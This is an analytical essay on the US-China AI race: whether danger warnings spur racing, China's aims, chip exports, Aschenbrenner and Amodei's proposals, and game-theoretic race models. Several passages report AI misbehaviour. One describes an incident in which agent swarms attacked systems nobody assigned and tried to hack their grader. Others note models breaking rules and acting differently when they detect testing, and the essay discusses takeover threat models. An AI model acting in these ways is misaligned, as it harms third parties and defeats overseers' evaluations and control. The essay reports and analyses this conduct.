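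When Senator Ted Cruz announced a hearing in 2025, he said that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations." That May the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which never became law. Supporters had warned that the United States would lose to China without it. When the Trump administration asked for advice on its AI plan, Google called for federal law to override state laws on the most advanced models. In its response, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times, by Transformer's count, and cited it in support of every proposal, including one to relax copyright restrictions on training data. Andreessen Horowitz funded a website telling Californians that SB 1047, the state's safety-testing bill, would "let China take the lead on AI."

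The argument about China doesn't depend on AGI. Zuckerberg testified in 2018 about the misuse of Facebook users' data by the consultancy Cambridge Analytica, and his prepared notes warned that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. Lobbyists who could use China to defend a social network would probably have used it to defend AI even if no one had predicted superintelligence. This is the best reason to think that, at least in fights over regulation, the warnings supplied little more than vocabulary.

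Abiri accepts that the people who make the argument also have real security concerns, so he tests it on its own terms. It works only if a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, safety rules slow companies enough to matter, and being first adds more security than hasty deployment takes away. Against the first condition, he cites Stanford University's AI Index. On Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from different models, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. The lead shrank even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity as China and $109 billion in private AI investment in 2024, against China's $9.3 billion. Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025) similarly argues that innovations spread so fast that the American edge means little, and that the race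 is "more a convenient fiction" than a conflict whose outcome matters.

These figures are evidence against the idea that a lead of a few months with an ordinary product is enough to win. They are weaker evidence against Aschenbrenner's view. He expects a lead to become decisive only when AI systems do most AI research themselves, and a narrow gap before that point doesn't show what would happen after it.

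AI companies benefit from the story of an AI race even if they win nothing lasting. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the fusion of economic and security goals a critical asset for American firms, because it brings them patronage from their own government and possibly from others.

### Whether the danger is a sales pitch too

Some critics think the companies also promote the danger. Disconnect's *Generative AI is a societal disaster* says the industry needed its own account of AI's drawbacks, and that Altman supplied one by warning of an existential threat. Because this threat lay in the future, there was "no reason not to charge full speed ahead" with present-day AI. The author calls the scenario science fiction.

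Altman may well have had that motive, but his warning could still be true, because whether AI could escape human control depends on how AI systems behave. His interests are a reason to look for experts who don't share them. Rendall and colleagues point out that many of the experts who signed the extinction statement are independent of the industry.

The charge of insincerity is also weaker evidence than it seems that warnings didn't cause the race. An insincere warning can be just as effective as a sincere one at making a minister want AI. If Altman exaggerated the danger to make his product sound powerful, and officials believed him about the power, the warning helped cause the race and he deserves more of the blame.

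A better objection is that companies seeking speed have mostly talked about China. The campaign against SB 1047 and OpenAI's advice to the Trump administration relied on rivalry, and a warning that AI might kill everyone would have been an odd way to appeal to a government that wanted fewer rules. Dario Amodei of Anthropic did combine such a warning with the rivalry argument. In July 2023 he told a Senate subcommittee that AI posed "extraordinarily grave threats" to national security within two to three years, and argued that a US pause in development would only hand power to adversaries. Abiri reads this as encouragement to accelerate. The testimony is a very strong example of a warning paired with an argument against slowing down, though that argument was based on rivalry.

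*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines how senators received such testimony in the Senate's hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024. Industry witnesses linked unfettered AI development to American values, and a number of senators then made the same connection. Transcripts can't show whether those senators already believed it, though in Washington in 2023 many of them probably did.

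### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

China is competing in AI, but there is much less evidence that its government is trying to reach superintelligence first. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke found in 2025 that China's leaders had not made AGI a national priority and that there were no signs of a major state investment like the Manhattan Project. Transformer notes that China's new five-year plan, released in March 2026, mentions general AI only cautiously. It adds that the government has made no concerted move to centralize computing power, as a serious state program would need to do. Zhipu AI, a Chinese company with declared AGI ambitions, had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

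Chinese researchers also disagree about what AGI is. Several prominent ones, including Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, think it will need a body to act in the physical world. The Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence," which suggests a technology with many uses, such as electricity, more than a weapon.

Abiri gives evidence on the other side. Xi Jinping told a Politburo study session in 2018 that China must occupy "the high ground" in core AI technologies, and the computer scientist Gao Wen wrote in People's Daily that AI was a strategic height that major powers compete for. In July 2023 Beijing dropped a plan to require companies to get a license before releasing generative AI, though it kept its security assessments and political controls. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* also cites a plan to invest 1 trillion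 yuan in AI and robotics, China's reported warning to its AI leaders not to travel to the United States, and a statement by Alibaba's chief executive that AGI was the company's main objective.

All of this is consistent with a government that regards AI as a matter of national strength and gives up some regulation to avoid slowing its companies. Such a government need not believe that the first country to build superintelligence wins everything. A text from Tsinghua CISS, a security research center in Beijing, calls the race story deeply misleading, but a Chinese institution would have reason to say so whether or not China was racing.

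Rendall and colleagues, writing in autumn 2026, conclude that China is not obviously talking or acting as if it means to beat the United States to superintelligence, "at any rate in public." They don't yet see the secrecy and technology controls that went with the nuclear arms race. The qualification about public behavior matters because, as Abiri observes, scholars have to infer Beijing's intentions from public messages and successive drafts of rules. A hidden program could exist, although it would presumably need data centers too large to hide for long. If China isn't racing, a shortage of chips may be as much the reason as a lack of interest, and in that case it could start racing when the shortage ends.

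### Selling chips to the rival

A state that believed its rival was about to gain permanent dominance would not normally sell that rival the means to do so. Consistent with this, the Biden administration tried to slow China by withholding advanced chips. Phenomenal World (2025) described the new priority under Trump as exporting the whole "American AI technology stack," from chips to models, around the world. By December 2025 the Trump administration had decided to let Nvidia ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. This decision is one reason Rendall and colleagues doubt that Washington is consistently racing.

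David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than to give China an incentive to build its own. He defined winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack." His colleague Sriram Krishnan called the notion of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong." Selling chips makes good sense if the contest is over market share and has no finish line, but very little if the buyer might use them to build a superintelligence next year. Yet *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026) criticizes the same administration's AI strategy for treating the competition as having a single finish line and a single victor.

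Chip sales aren't conclusive, because a racing state might sell chips if it thought that withholding them backfired. Abiri mentions that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, built a model that rivaled OpenAI's using chips that Nvidia had weakened to comply with the controls. He suspects that Chinese engineers learned to use chips more efficiently because they were scarce. Nvidia also lobbied for the sales. Still, an administration that expected the first country with AGI to gain a decisive strategic advantage would have found the risk of selling hard to accept, and this administration had advisers who didn't expect that.

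### Rivalry with and without the prize

People who blame the warnings and people who blame rivalry both think that officials wanted to beat China. They disagree about whether officials also had to believe that AI would bring decisive power. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, describes an American strategy based on the belief that whoever reaches AGI first gains a permanent advantage, so the United States must go as fast as possible and deny China chips. Yujia He and Heeks, in *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, find a more ordinary motive behind talk of an AI cold war. They find that officials and commentators see technologies with both civilian and military uses as key to national security and ideological competition.

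States fear a rival's lead only in something useful, but the stakes can be much smaller than world domination. Ó hÉigeartaigh expects some officials to keep treating superintelligence as fantasy while the wish to stay ahead in a "normal" technology appears to justify "at least some of the same actions."

The change of administration gives a rough idea of which actions those are. Trump, who says that whoever wins AI wins, revoked Biden's executive order on AI safety on his first day in office, and his administration then sped up data centers and military purchases. Several of its senior advisers rejected the idea that AGI was near, so rivalry and commercial pressure were enough for deregulation. They weren't enough to sustain the strict denial of chips, which had been the policy of officials who took AGI more seriously. The power claim probably also matters to any government that knowingly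 accepts a serious risk of losing control, because market share would be an absurd reason to accept it, though a government that considers AGI a fantasy could run the same risk without knowing it.

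## Whether the danger is a reason to lead or to stop

Some people who think that superintelligence would give its owner decisive power, and might also escape that owner's control, conclude that the United States should build it first. Others with the same two beliefs conclude that nobody should build it, at least for now. If the first group is persuasive, even an official who takes the danger seriously may want to hurry.

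### Aschenbrenner's case for a lead

Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024, is the best-known case for going first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe it as reportedly influential in US policy circles.

He begins with how fast AI could advance. Language models had improved steadily as companies gave them more computing power and better algorithms, and he thought it plausible that the same trend would produce AGI by 2027. Companies could then run huge numbers of AI researchers, which might make a decade of algorithmic progress within a year. Superintelligence would follow before other countries had much time to react.

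A country with superintelligence would hold a military advantage "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons." One of his fears was that a dictatorship with that advantage could make its rule permanent. Rendall and colleagues, who oppose racing, call this fear reasonable because superintelligence could be so useful for coercion and manipulation.

Aschenbrenner treats the danger as a reason to be well ahead. If two countries are nearly level, neither can stop for a few months to fix a fault in its AI without risking falling behind. "A healthy lead gives us room to maneuver," he writes. The leader could "cash in" part of that lead by doing extra work on alignment during the intelligence explosion.

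Aschenbrenner thought Washington could oversee an international safety regime from a position of strength, but he didn't think a treaty was possible before then. He reasoned that governments that took superintelligence seriously enough to fear it would also understand the value of a few months' head start, so each would expect the others to break the agreement.

Aschenbrenner takes the danger into account. If someone is bound to build superintelligence soon, the outcome depends a good deal on whether the first builder has time to be careful, and a builder two years ahead of its rival has more time than one two weeks ahead.

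But Rendall and colleagues point out that for the plan to work, the United States would have to reach superintelligence without provoking China into a preventive war. It would then have to intimidate the Chinese government into accepting its safety regime, or disarm and overthrow it without unacceptable losses. The United States would also have to want to use its lead to work on safety. The Trump administration has announced that it seeks "global AI dominance," they write, but has shown little concern for whether a superintelligence would be aligned.

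A promise of this kind has a small precedent. OpenAI once planned to build an automated alignment researcher and use it to align more powerful systems. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that the company disbanded the team responsible in 2024 and reportedly never gave it the promised 20 percent of the company's computing power. Aschenbrenner could reply that this supports him, since OpenAI had competitors close behind it and a country with a comfortable lead would not. But OpenAI evidently didn't feel comfortable even though it was among the leaders of its industry.

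Gideon Futerman, a researcher at Oxford, made a different charge in *Against Aschenbrenner* (2024). He accused Aschenbrenner of national securitization, which means recasting a threat to humanity as a threat to one nation. He argued that once readers accept that the free world is what needs saving, they stop considering joint restraint, and the race that Aschenbrenner's essay presents as inevitable becomes more likely. This is an objection to the essay's effects more than to its truth. If China were certain to race whatever Americans wrote, the national version would be accurate. Futerman therefore needed to show that restraint was possible, and he and Corin Katzke tried to do so later that year in *The Manhattan Trap*.

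### Amodei's proposal to spend the lead

Dario Amodei has come closest to asking the United States to use its lead in AI to slow down. He runs Anthropic, one of the companies that would have to do so.

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei wanted a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" while offering to share AI's benefits with countries that cooperated. He hoped for an "eternal 1991," a reference to the year the Soviet Union broke up. Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* cites this as an example of language that would reasonably make Beijing and Moscow fear for their security.

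By January 2026 he was more worried. In another long essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that the world was "considerably closer to real danger" than in 2023, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), though he still rejected "doomerism." Semafor summarized his advice as saying that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies and carefully enough to avoid catastrophe, with the help of export controls on chips. That leaves open what to do when speed and care conflict. In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello to another tree.

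In September, Amodei (2026) favored caution, up to a point. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he asked the industry to slow down and gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. Second, in what he called the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and had tried to hack the "grader" that evaluated their performance. Nobody was hurt, but he feared that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm that was no better aligned could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

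He also defended not having asked sooner. The question in 2023, he wrote, was "what would you do with the extra time?" Models were then too weak to deceive anyone much, and studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks that researchers now have models worth studying and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

His proposal fell well short of a halt. Companies would keep training models but take longer to make them safe. Each would give independent evaluators the same access as employees, much as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks, and Anthropic immediately committed to doing this. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

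The plan also lets democracies slow down only by the length of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, calls this limit "the China clause." Amodei agrees with Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger" to the United States and the world. Amodei expects the Chinese projects to take risks with alignment and, if nothing goes wrong, to be able to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

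This is Aschenbrenner's idea of using a lead to slow down, except that Amodei wants to begin now. Slowing down without losing the lead requires knowing how long it is, and Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on AI and education, asks what it is a lead in. The United States might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problem while China has AI running in more factories. An American company might release the best model in September and a Chinese one a better model in October. Drones also need minerals, factories and trained soldiers. Bauschard asks whether a given advantage is large enough to defeat the other side's countermeasures, and whether it would survive the next release. If nobody can answer, "slow down by as much as you are ahead" is hard to follow, and a company that would rather not slow down can always say that the lead has gone.

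Bauschard also sees a contradiction in the essay. Amodei warns that AI could escape human control, but when he turns to China he assumes the same systems will obey whichever government owns them. This criticism is a little unfair, since Amodei does mention the alignment risks in China. But he contrasts them with risks that "US companies are carefully preventing," even though he wrote the essay partly because an American company's agents had attacked targets nobody gave them. He also acknowledges less severe incidents at Anthropic.

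Amodei also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them. This fits his plan, because a longer American lead would leave more room to slow down, but it also makes the plan's last step, cooperation with China, harder. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports an objection from Xiang Ligang, a Chinese commentator on technology policy, that Amodei accepts that pacing will eventually require cooperation with China, yet advocates restrictions to slow China down and openly seeks to widen the American lead. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) objects instead that the plan would help China. Amodei perhaps only partly meets Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's definition of a racer, since he wants to hold back the competitor but also wants rules that hold back his own side.

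In November Amodei went further on rules in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlining legislation that would include a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He still called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable." He wrote that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes AI can be built safely. If Anthropic ever came to believe it could not, "we would stop." His case against stopping therefore depends heavily on that belief, and the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts it without really arguing for it.

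### Why a decisive prize makes the race dangerous

Katja Grace, who studies the risks of AI, argued in *AI Is Not an Arms Race*, a May 2023 essay for *Time*, that a country that speeds up in an ordinary arms race may end up ahead, but the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself. She compared the situation to a crowd standing on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by walking carefully, but someone may decide to sprint because he thinks he can do it more carefully than his neighbor, who might sprint anyway, even though being in front won't help him if the ice breaks.

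Whether Aschenbrenner's case for racing is foolish depends on how dangerous it would be to win. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, are sure that it would be fatal. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that any group that built a superintelligence with methods like today's would kill everyone on Earth. Developers train a modern AI rather than write it line by line, and training rewards the right behavior without revealing what produced it. As Rendall and colleagues explain, many different goals can lead to the same behavior in training, so an AI may act very differently once people use it.

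Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI grown in this way to want things nobody chose, and a superintelligent one to take whatever it needs to get them, including what people need to live. Developers can practice only on AIs too weak to kill everyone, and what they learn has to work the first time on one that is strong enough. If that is right, a lead over China is worthless, because an American superintelligence would be as deadly to Americans as a Chinese one.

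Few people are so certain, and the rest of the case against racing doesn't require that certainty. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is. They accept the assumptions behind the case for racing and work out what else would follow from them.

War is one consequence. A rival that saw a decisive advantage coming would have good reason to stop it early, through sabotage or a limited strike on data centers. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid this, and none of them helps the case for racing:

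- Its rivals might not have noticed what superintelligence could do. But then they aren't racing, and the United States has no need to hurry.
- It might keep the project secret. But the project would need so much energy, equipment and staff that this is unlikely.
- Its rivals might think they could still win. But then the race is very close, and nobody has a lead to spend on safety.

Espionage creates a similar bind. If a rival's spies can steal the work, the lead disappears, and if they can't, the rival may turn to force. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that Beijing might move against Taiwan or attack American interests if it believed American companies were nearing AGI. Katzke and Futerman recall in *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security*, a short version of their argument for AI Frontiers, that the atomic bomb brought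 the United States unparalleled influence and then an arms race. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war between one in three and even.

The conditions for a decisive advantage also make loss of control more likely. Such an advantage would have to come from a very fast jump in capability, because rivals could keep up or step in if AI improved gradually. A jump that fast would leave developers little time to test whether the methods that controlled the last system still work on the next one.

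A country that got through all this might not remain a democracy. Whoever controlled the system, whether a company, a project leader or some part of the security services, would hold the same advantage over fellow citizens that the country held over its rivals. Katzke and Futerman think this advantage would make a coup far more likely to succeed. The Framers' checks and balances work partly because soldiers can refuse an illegal order. For Americans to "rely on the wisdom of the Framers," as Aschenbrenner hoped, somebody would have to build an AI that also refuses such orders, working in secret and in a hurry.

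Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that the winner might run these risks without gaining dominance. An AI that can dominate another fifteen capability levels below it may not be able to dominate one a single level below, so a country could win by a month and gain nothing decisive. They doubt that anyone could build a large lead, since a determined state can steal a company's models. They rate AI companies' cybersecurity in 2025 at level two or three on a five-level scale. An intelligence explosion might still produce a large lead, but they answer that people would then be especially likely to lose control of the AI, and their country would not dominate anyone.

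Together, these arguments are very effective against someone who thinks the prize is enormous and the race is safe, but less so against someone who admits the race is dangerous and thinks losing it would be worse. Katzke and Futerman concede that a state might rationally build superintelligence despite some risk to humanity, if it expected to keep control and feared that a rival would otherwise build it. They respond that both states would prefer that neither built it, so each mainly needs to be able to trust the other.

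Another weakness of the argument about war is that it requires foreign leaders to believe in superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. They think an attack would be more likely if the other side's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion.

### Stopping alone and stopping together

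The usual reply is that one country cannot stop by itself. Bauschard criticizes Amodei but agrees with him about that. Yudkowsky and Soares in effect agree too, since they want a treaty that binds every country. It would put large collections of advanced chips under international monitoring, and they suggest a threshold as low as eight of the best chips of 2024. They also want the signatories to destroy any data center that breaks the rules, even in a country that never signed. Believing that nobody can control superintelligence therefore removes the reason to build it first, but it can give a state a reason to attack another country that tries.

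Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say what a country should do if it were certain that its rival would race regardless. They think no country is in that position. They observed in 2025 that governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, that researchers still moved between countries, and that companies were publishing many leading models for anyone to download. If no race had begun, the United States could avoid provoking one by holding back, which would leave time to bargain.

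The case for leading can also persuade the other side. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang 2026) quotes, in translation, a September 2026 blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese company DeepSeek. Liu expects AI to match him at his specialty, a kind of low-level programming, within a year. He keeps working because other companies would develop models that end his career anyway, and he especially does not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. Liu was speaking for himself, not for Beijing, and the race he describes is between companies. Still, he and Amodei both believe that the technology is coming and that the wrong people, meaning the other side, might get it first. Aschenbrenner's plan requires a rival to fall behind and stay there, but a rival who shares his view of the stakes has a strong motive to catch up.

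Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that states deter one another by threatening to sabotage any project aimed at superintelligence, an arrangement they call mutually assured AI malfunction. This would not require states to trust each other or win the race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it might provide more time. But better chips and algorithms would eventually let developers do without the giant data centers that make good targets. And if the data centers became too secure to hack, states would have to threaten missile strikes instead.

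### What the two camps disagree about

Both camps think AI could be decisive and could be catastrophic. They disagree about how likely loss of control is, whether a lead makes it less likely, and whether anyone could check that a rival was keeping an agreement.

Amodei argues that the chance of an AI disaster isn't fixed, because developers decide how carefully to train a model and whether to hold it back. He thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small." In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he objected that pessimists rely on a hidden assumption that a powerful AI would single-mindedly pursue one narrow goal. A critic in the LessWrong discussion *On the Adolescence of Technology* replied that this was "a carefully argued conclusion," not a hidden assumption.

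The evidence doesn't settle whether the danger is a reason to lead or to stop. Rose Hadshar, whose 2023 review Rendall and colleagues cite, found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI posed a large existential risk or that it posed none. Newer evidence shows that AI systems have knowingly broken the rules meant to constrain them, and that frontier models can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes change their behavior accordingly. These findings are evidence against the view that control would be easy, but they don't show that another two years of work would fail.

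Whether a lead would help depends largely on how a country gets it. People who favor racing argue that researchers need powerful models to learn how to align them, and Amodei makes the same point in his remark about bacteria. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that if a race doubles the speed of development, each generation of AI lasts half as long before a stronger one replaces it, so researchers have half as much time to learn from it.

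They also borrow a model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. In it, a developer is safe as long as its most capable AI is still within the range it can handle safely. Tests can warn that the developer is about to leave that range, but the warning is of little use if the developer isn't in a position to stop. An existing lead can therefore make AI safer, provided the country uses it to slow down or stop when necessary. But a country that hurries to build a lead uses up some of the time it hopes to gain.

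A lead helps much less with dangers that remain after the alignment problem is solved. The owner of an obedient superintelligence could misuse it, and people might gradually hand over power to well-behaved machines because their competitors were doing so. Laws and treaties have to deal with these dangers, and better models don't make either much faster to write.

The disagreement about verification is the most practical, and it also divides the opponents of racing. Katzke and Futerman are hopeful because they think a superintelligence project would look quite different from civilian AI and be separate from the rest of the economy, and that inspections have worked best under those conditions. Amodei's account of 2026 makes this harder to believe. The companies he describes sell AI to the public, and their AI also increasingly helps build the next AI. An inspector would have to tell a dangerous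 training run from a commercial one in the same building. This may be why Amodei wants evaluators inside the companies, where they can look at the training itself.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that restrictions could hold in the long run, because better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. They put more hope in sharing safety research, which requires less trust because no state gains when its rival loses control. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. But shared research would make a race safer without ending it, and it would not help a government that feared a rival's well-controlled superintelligence.

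### When a danger is thought manageable

People who think a careful builder could manage the danger have a reason to want the most careful builder to lead, and most governments will assume that builder is their own. The danger then adds to the case for racing, since a reckless rival might destroy everyone, not just win. If nobody can manage the danger, the builder's care is irrelevant, and a government that understood this would have no use for a lead except in bargaining. Between these extremes, whether to race or stop depends on how bad the government thinks losing would be.

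A warning can speed up a race even if officials accept all of it. An official who accepted everything in Aschenbrenner's essay would want to hurry because of the danger, while one who accepted everything in Yudkowsky and Soares's book would want a treaty. People who complain about "doomsday" talk in general miss this difference. A warning that does not address whether anyone could control the technology, such as the one-sentence extinction statement of 2023, lets officials decide that for themselves.

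New evidence of danger won't necessarily bring the camps together either. Amodei cites the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, as do Rendall and colleagues. Rendall and colleagues use it as an example of why developers can't yet rely on AI to do what they intend, which is part of their case that the United States should avoid provoking a race at all. Amodei took it as a reason to slow down by as much as the American lead allows.

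## How beliefs about the prize and the danger change a state's choice

A government that fully believes in the danger of AI may still race if it thinks that losing to a rival would be worse. Economists and political scientists have built models of how large the prize must be for that to happen, and how great the danger must be to prevent it. These models show which beliefs a warning would have to change, though they can't show what any official thought.

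### An invented example

The following numbers are illustrative, not estimates. Two states each choose whether to race to superintelligence or hold back. Each state gets W if it wins, −W if it loses, −1,000 if there is a catastrophe, and 0 if both hold back. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if one state races and 30 percent if both do, because each pushes the other to move faster. A state that races alone wins unless there is a catastrophe. If both race and there is no catastrophe, each is equally likely to win.

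Suppose W is 100 and the rival races. A state that holds back has a 10 percent chance of losing 1,000 and a 90 percent chance of losing 100, which comes to −190 on average. If it races too, its chances of winning and losing the prize cancel out, but it has a 30 percent chance of losing 1,000, which comes to −300 on average.

| Prize (W) | Rival's choice | Average result of holding back | Average result of racing |
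| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | Races | −190 | −300 |
| 100 | Holds back | 0 | −10 |
| 300 | Races | −370 | −300 |
| 300 | Holds back | 0 | 170 |

Whatever its rival does, each state does better by holding back if the prize is 100 and by racing if it is 300, even though the danger is the same and both believe in it fully. The larger prize creates a prisoner's dilemma, in which both states race and get −300 each, although they would get 0 if both held back.

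So a warning could start a race merely by tripling officials' estimate of the prize, even if they fully believed what it said about the danger. But racing is much easier to explain if officials discount the danger. A state that put the danger at zero would race for any prize, while one that accepted these odds would race only for a prize above about 111 if its rival held back, or above about 222 if its rival raced.

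A stronger warning about the danger can undo the effect. If the prize stays at 300 and two racers always run three times the risk of one, a state does better to hold back against a racing rival once the two-racer risk passes about 39 percent, and against a restrained rival once it passes about 69 percent. Between those figures, each state wants to race if the other holds back and to hold back if the other races, as in the game of chicken. Officials who put this risk in that range might announce early and loudly that they are racing, hoping the other side gives way.

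These thresholds depend on how much worse a catastrophe is than losing, and in the example it is only about three times as bad as losing a prize of 300. If a catastrophe counted as a loss of 10,000 instead of 1,000, holding back would be best at the original odds of 10 and 30 percent, even with the larger prize. An official who thinks that rule by a rival would be nearly as bad as extinction will race at odds that would horrify most other people. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who set out the case for racing in a similar table, advise readers to trust the order of the numbers, not their size.

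### A danger that nobody can reduce alone

The example assumes that a second racer adds to the danger. Suppose instead that the rival is racing and the chance of catastrophe is 30 percent whether or not the other state joins. With a prize of 100, joining comes to −300 on average. Holding back comes to −370, which is −300 for the catastrophe plus a 70 percent chance of losing 100. The catastrophe adds −300 to both options, so it doesn't affect the choice. If the danger were 90 percent, joining would still be better, at −900 compared with −910.

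In general, if the chance of catastrophe is q with one racer and p with two, a state whose rival is already racing does better by joining when (1 − q) × W is greater than (p − q) × 1,000. The risk of catastrophe weighs against joining only by p − q, the danger that the second state itself would add. A warning therefore gives an official no reason to hold back if he concludes from it that somebody will build superintelligence and that it will probably end badly whatever his own country does.

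*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models two countries that choose at the same moment between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. One of them is certain to develop AGI. The first to do so gets A and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the catastrophic risk. If only one accelerates, the other has a chance x, below one half, of developing AGI first.

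Accelerating alone therefore gains a country (0.5 − x) × (A − B). If x is 0.2 and coming first is worth 100 more than coming second, the gain is 30. If c is below 30, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma and both accelerate. If c is above 30, they are in a coordination game, in which neither wants to accelerate first but each will if it expects the other to. *The Manhattan Trap* calls its own version of this game a trust dilemma.

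Once the rival accelerates, a country bears c whether or not it accelerates too, so the danger gives it no reason to hold back alone. A claim about AI's danger can only make joint restraint stable, and only if both governments believe it. If Beijing accepted the danger and Washington didn't, Washington would accelerate and Beijing would follow. A claim about AI's power can start a race even if only one government believes it. This asymmetry works against anyone whose warning makes both claims, but it depends on the assumption that one accelerating country creates the whole danger. In the invented example, where a second racer triples the danger, a state that valued the prize at 100 would stay out even if its rival valued it at 300 and raced.

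Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that changing this assumption would change the game, and that real governments, unlike the two countries in their model, may not share the same view of the benefits and risks. They also consider a version with many rounds, in which AGI could arrive in any round and both countries earn something from ordinary AI until it does. Restraint is easier to sustain if AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, because the countries then care more about the returns from ordinary AI. So when the advantage of coming first outweighs the risk, a warning that AGI is only a few years away could make restraint harder, even if it contained nothing about AI's power. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, also starts from a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, but there the states end up sabotaging each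 other.

The most pessimistic published result comes from *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025). In its model, two players decide when to deploy AGI, the winner takes nearly everything, and a failure ruins both. The severity of the ruin cancels out of the decision about when to deploy, so making it worse doesn't delay either player. It does lower the expected value of deploying, which widens what Tan calls the "suicide region", the range of conditions in which players deploy even though they expect to lose by it. Tan concludes that even a "warning shot", a disaster short of extinction, would not slow the race.

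Tan says he differs from Abraham and colleagues because they model a choice made before the race begins, whereas his players are already racing and assume their rival will accelerate. The distinction is fair, but his result depends mostly on the assumptions that waiting doesn't reduce a player's risk of ruin and that the loser gets almost nothing. Tan also shows that the suicide region closes if the winner has to share enough of the prize, so in his model lowering the stakes deters racing even when warnings about the danger do not.

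### When more danger brings more caution

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Drew Fudenberg of MIT and Andrew Koh of Columbia reach nearly the opposite conclusion about danger. They model two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety research advances at its own steady pace. There is no risk as long as the more advanced firm stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible, and it becomes more likely the further the leader gets ahead of safety research. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

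When the risk is low, the only equilibrium of the main kind studied is for both firms to race. (An equilibrium is a pair of strategies that neither firm wants to abandon while the other keeps to its own.) When the risk is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, but pacing is. Under pacing, a firm that gets too far ahead of safety research pauses until either the research or its rival catches up. Danger restrains these firms because the leader's own speed creates it, so pausing makes the leader safer. Each firm can also see what the other has done and respond.

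In between, racing and pacing are both equilibria, because each firm will do what it expects the other to do. Here, talk of an inevitable race could do harm by changing what each side expects of the other, even if it changed nobody's estimate of the prize or the danger. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's 2018 worry about race rhetoric makes most sense in this range.

Secrecy makes pacing harder. If firms can hide new capabilities for a while before deploying them, a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. An earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), examines what happens when stopping is permanent and each firm learns of the other's decision only after a delay. If the delay is long enough, there are equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain.

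The same paper considers a firm that suspects its rival is the kind that never stops. If the suspicion is strong enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even when both firms are rational and would rather stop. So a warning that portrays the rival as a fanatic could cause a race that neither side wanted. Fudenberg and Koh open the paper with an exchange from Davos in January 2026, when an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Amodei agreed, but added that a mutual pause would be very hard to enforce.

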